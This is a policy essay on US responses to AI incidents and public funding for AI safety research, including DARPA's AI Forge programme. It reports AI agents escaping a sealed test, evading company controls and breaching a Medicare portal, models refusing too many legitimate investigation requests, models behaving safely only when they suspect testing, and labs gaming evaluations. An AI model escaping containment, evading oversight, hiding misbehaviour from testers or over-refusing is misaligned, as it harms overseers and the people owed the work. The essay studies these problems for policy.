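*US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (The Star, 2026) reported that by mid-August the administration had still said very little publicly about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. A letter from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked OpenAI when the agent had started the test and when it had begun trying to get around the company's controls. Under a working incident plan, officials would have asked the company those questions on the first day. They may have known more than they said publicly, since *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*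 (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was secretly working with AI companies on safety measures.

The five senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc", referring mainly to its restrictions on access to new models. On the escape itself, they wrote that the government "cannot be passive". They also reported that Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because the leading American models refused too many of the requests involved. The government could fix this with a contingency plan that lets trusted investigators use American models without those refusals.

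Members of Congress have proposed laws to fill some of these gaps. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to disclose significant incidents, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model. That power would be of little use without prompt reporting, because even OpenAI didn't know for several days in July that a model needed to be halted.

### Foreign governments and the problem of attribution

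Foreign governments can wait even longer for news of incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The American guidance published that October recommends that labs coordinate with affected parties but doesn't require it.

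Silence could be more dangerous between rivals, because one may mistake a runaway agent from the other's country for a deliberate attack. Egan and colleagues had proposed talks with China on responding to AI incidents. Their precedent was a convention on assistance after nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Through such a channel, one government can tell the other that an intrusion was an accident, though the other still has to decide whether to believe it.

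Early warning may have to rely on little evidence. In an interview on 29 November 2026, Jeremie Harris said that investigators could not confidently attribute individual cyberattacks, and that states may plant clues that point to another country. EconoTimes' *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Discovery as Attack Attribution Remains Difficult* reports that Harris, asked about recent disruptions at the Federal Aviation Administration and the bank JPMorgan Chase, thought it unlikely that swarms of AI agents had played a part but said it was impossible to know. He suggested that hurried software fixes might have caused the disruptions, since a patch can conflict with other systems, but he did not establish this.

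A contingency plan that starts by identifying the attacker could stall at the first step. Agencies can isolate affected systems and warn other operators before they know who was responsible or whether AI was involved, but retaliation has to wait for better evidence.

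## Public money for safety research and standards

The third line of effort in Gladstone AI's plan calls for the government to fund AI safety and security research directly, and to write and update standards for AI developers. Harris and colleagues argue that investment in AI's capabilities is outpacing the development of safeguards, so frontier labs may be unable to handle the dangers of their own systems. Contingency plans also depend on this research, because officials can contain a runaway AI system only if researchers have worked out how. The plan's executive summary gives no figure for the cost.

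The research would include "AGI-scalable" alignment, meaning methods that should keep working when AI systems reach AGI. Many current methods may fail at that point because they depend on people judging a model's answers. Once a model can write a program that its human raters can't check, it can get a high rating for work that only looks right. Other AI systems could look for the errors, but researchers would then have to show that those systems are reliable.

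The executive summary cites a July 2023 post as support for its claim that safeguards are falling behind. The post, in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI's new alignment team, is informed opinion rather than measurement. The Institute for Progress (IFP) later estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment makes up around 2% of published AI papers. That share is small, but it excludes the labs' unpublished work, and nobody knows what the right share would be. More direct evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test, a containment failure at one of the best-funded labs in the world.

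### Three levels of access

The plan separates safety research by the access it requires. Some studies need only open models, which anyone can download, and researchers can share the results with everyone. One question that suits such studies is how developers can detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by adding malicious files to the training data. The question appears in *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A university team could plant a backdoor in an open model and see which tests find it.

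Other work needs the labs' own models. Academic researchers have begun to trace a model's behaviour to the internal mechanisms that cause it, and DARPA wants to know whether such methods can predict how a model will behave in serious use. To find out, researchers would have to look inside frontier models that companies keep secret. The government would arrange access and help pay for secure facilities, because a frontier model would be easy to steal from an ordinary university server. Highly secure computing takes a long time to set up, as FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* points out, so the government would have to start well before researchers needed it.

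The third level is classified national security work, such as testing whether a new model could break into a particular military network. Researchers can do this only if they know the network's weaknesses and can use the model without its usual refusals. The NSA's tests under Executive Order 14409 belong at this level. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for this testing. These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

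Fewer people can check the work at each step up these levels. A mistake in a classified study may go uncorrected for years, whereas another team can catch one in a study of an open model by repeating the experiment. This is a good reason to do research on open models whenever they are capable enough to answer the question.

### Standards and the limits of testing

Safety standards would set out what developers should test for and what precautions they should take. In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), METR asked the government to lead on narrow, formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But such standards rely on tests that Gladstone itself warned have serious weaknesses.

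A single success in a test proves that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring the ability out.

Testers have a similar problem with rare failures. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But a model with a 0.3% failure rate would still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. This bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when users keep finding new things to do with a model.

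A developer can also game the tests. It can train the model on similar questions, correct the specific failures that testers found without correcting their cause, or submit a version that differs from the one it uses internally. One of the experts Gladstone interviewed believed that a lab was gaming its tests. Gaming a test is harder if the developer doesn't know its details in advance and doesn't choose the evaluator. For this reason, someone who doubts that the government should fund research could still want it to run or commission tests.

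Developers train models to do well on tests, and the training text contains many examples of people behaving better when watched. A model that can distinguish a test from real use could therefore also behave well only in the test. DARPA treats this as an unsolved problem and wants new tests that change faster than AI agents can learn to recognise them.

Gladstone's 2024 warning about this mostly concerned future systems, but it now applies to current ones. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. The more often a model suspects a test, the less its test results reveal about how it will behave in real use.

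Suppose a model breaks its operator's rules in 3% of test scenarios, but detects that 80% of the scenarios are tests and breaks no rules in those. All its violations then fall in the remaining 20%, where the rate is 3%/0.2 = 15%. The higher figure would be a better guide to real use, but testers can't easily calculate it, because the model's output may not show when it has detected a test.

Because of these problems, a standard shouldn't treat a passed test as sufficient. It could also require developers to confine a model as though it were untrustworthy, monitor what it does and, where the methods exist, examine its internal workings. DARPA's agenda takes roughly this approach and would combine test results with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment.

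In its 2025 plan, the White House committed the federal government to supporting research on measuring and evaluating AI. It told NIST to publish guidance for agencies that test AI systems for their own use, and CAISI to hold meetings for agencies and researchers at least twice a year. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework. Official standards can change with the administration, which makes them less dependable for developers planning several years ahead.

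### Could the labs do the research better?

Companies already have good reasons to fix failures that drive customers away. But Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that they are likely to neglect expensive basic research into how models acquire unexpected abilities. They are also likely to neglect dangers that arise when many AI agents interact, because it is unclear who would be liable. Public funders can pay for work on both. They can also require researchers to publish their results, including those that embarrass a lab, and can train specialists who don't work for one. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship to train such specialists, which would cost around $40 million a year, including fast research grants.

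The labs have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists. OpenAI argues that this puts them in a "unique position" to do alignment research that independent researchers would find difficult. The argument is strong for research on a lab's newest models, which its staff can study long before outsiders have access. But OpenAI evidently does not think the labs should do all the work, since it made the argument while announcing a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created.

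It is also easier for a lab to let outside researchers study its models than to make its own employees independent of the company. To provide that access, Kraprayoon proposes a consortium of government, universities and AI companies, in which the companies would provide models and computing credits and keep the right to sell products based on the results. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the companies' cooperation. Interpretability researchers need to see a model's internal workings, so access to only the model's answers doesn't help them much.

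Even if the government should fund this research, it may do so badly. According to IFP, American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and lead researchers spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 47-fold (2^(20/3.6)) during a 20-month wait. The model a team proposed to study may be obsolete by the time the money arrives.

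Kraprayoon cites an earlier National Science Foundation programme of small, quick grants, in which more than 10% of projects were tied to "transformative" results. This suggests that the government could fund useful work if it avoided its usual procedures. Such grants are worth trying because a disappointing grant programme would do much less harm than a badly written law. It would still do some harm if it kept good researchers busy with applications or paid for work that mainly made AI more capable.

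### AI Forge

The White House plan called for a DARPA programme, run with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, to research interpretability (why AI systems behave as they do), control (keeping them to their operators' intentions) and robustness against deliberate attack. It also promised to prioritise these subjects in a forthcoming national research strategy and proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems. IAPS researchers welcomed the programme but wanted it to include neglected subjects, such as interactions between AI agents.

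The administration's reasons differ from Gladstone's. It wants to use AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and it can't do so confidently if nobody can predict what a system will do. The National Science Foundation (NSF) adds that companies neglect many of these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could accept both arguments.

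The resulting programme, AI Forge, nevertheless covers much of what Gladstone wanted. DARPA defines control as building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to Gladstone's idea of alignment. The programme's agenda includes both badly chosen goals, as with the CoastRunners boat, and badly learned ones, as with the CoinRun agent. It also covers defences for groups of AI agents, which partly meets IAPS's request.

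Military needs still affect the choice of problems. One of the agenda's challenges is to secure systems that keep learning after release, and DARPA holds that their benefits outweigh the risks. An alignment researcher might first ask whether anyone should deploy them, since a system that keeps changing may lose the safe behaviour its developers tested. The emphasis on attackers is less of a problem. CNAS (2026) found that many tools can detect both sabotaged and misaligned systems. But misalignment can arise in training without any attacker, and may get worse as systems become more capable, so defences against sabotage can't replace alignment research.

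AI Forge has moved slowly by the standards of the field. The White House called for it in a July 2025 plan, and DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies in January 2026. The first research agenda, with 15 challenges, came out that June. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page on the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Each project lasts 12 months, so even one that began in autumn 2026 would not finish until autumn 2027.

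Some of the programme's rules also seem poorly suited to finding the best research. A university can submit only one proposal per cycle, however many AI safety researchers it has. If it sends several, reviewers evaluate only the first that meets the formal requirements. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, which excludes some of the people best qualified to lead the work.

Other rules are more sensible. Researchers get cloud access to frontier models and are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so the labs and other developers can use them. DARPA also revises its questions every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists questions for the second cycle that are closer to Gladstone's concern with AGI, including how to control AI systems that do research by themselves and how to verify scientific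 results from systems that exceed human expertise.

### How much money is there?

IFP estimated in 2025 that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment receives roughly $100 million a year. This estimate covers the whole field and is not a federal budget. The UK's Alignment Project has £27 million, including contributions from partners such as OpenAI, and is funding 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million isn't an annual figure, so it can't simply be added to IFP's estimate.

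AI Forge capped each first-cycle project at $1.5 million, which covers salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. If it funded twenty projects at the cap, it would add $30 million, a substantial amount for a field of this size. CAISI's budget for evaluations and standards is separate.

Some larger federal sums are easy to mistake for safety funding. Soon after the White House plan, NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub. Part of that money comes from Capital One and Intel, and the institutes work on subjects such as mental health, new materials and drug development.

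The Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 to a set of national science and technology challenges, according to Skinner, writing for the research policy organisation SSTI. A central part is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing project whose budget would rise from $30 million to $150 million. The project is unrelated to AI Forge, despite the similar name. It might help defend against biological weapons designed with AI, but it doesn't fund research on making AI systems safer.

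The government could spend more on safety research without waiting for Congress. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to security and reliability, and start the proposed fellowship as a pilot costing $5–10 million. Dedicated funding from Congress would still help, because a programme that officials create by moving money may end when they leave.
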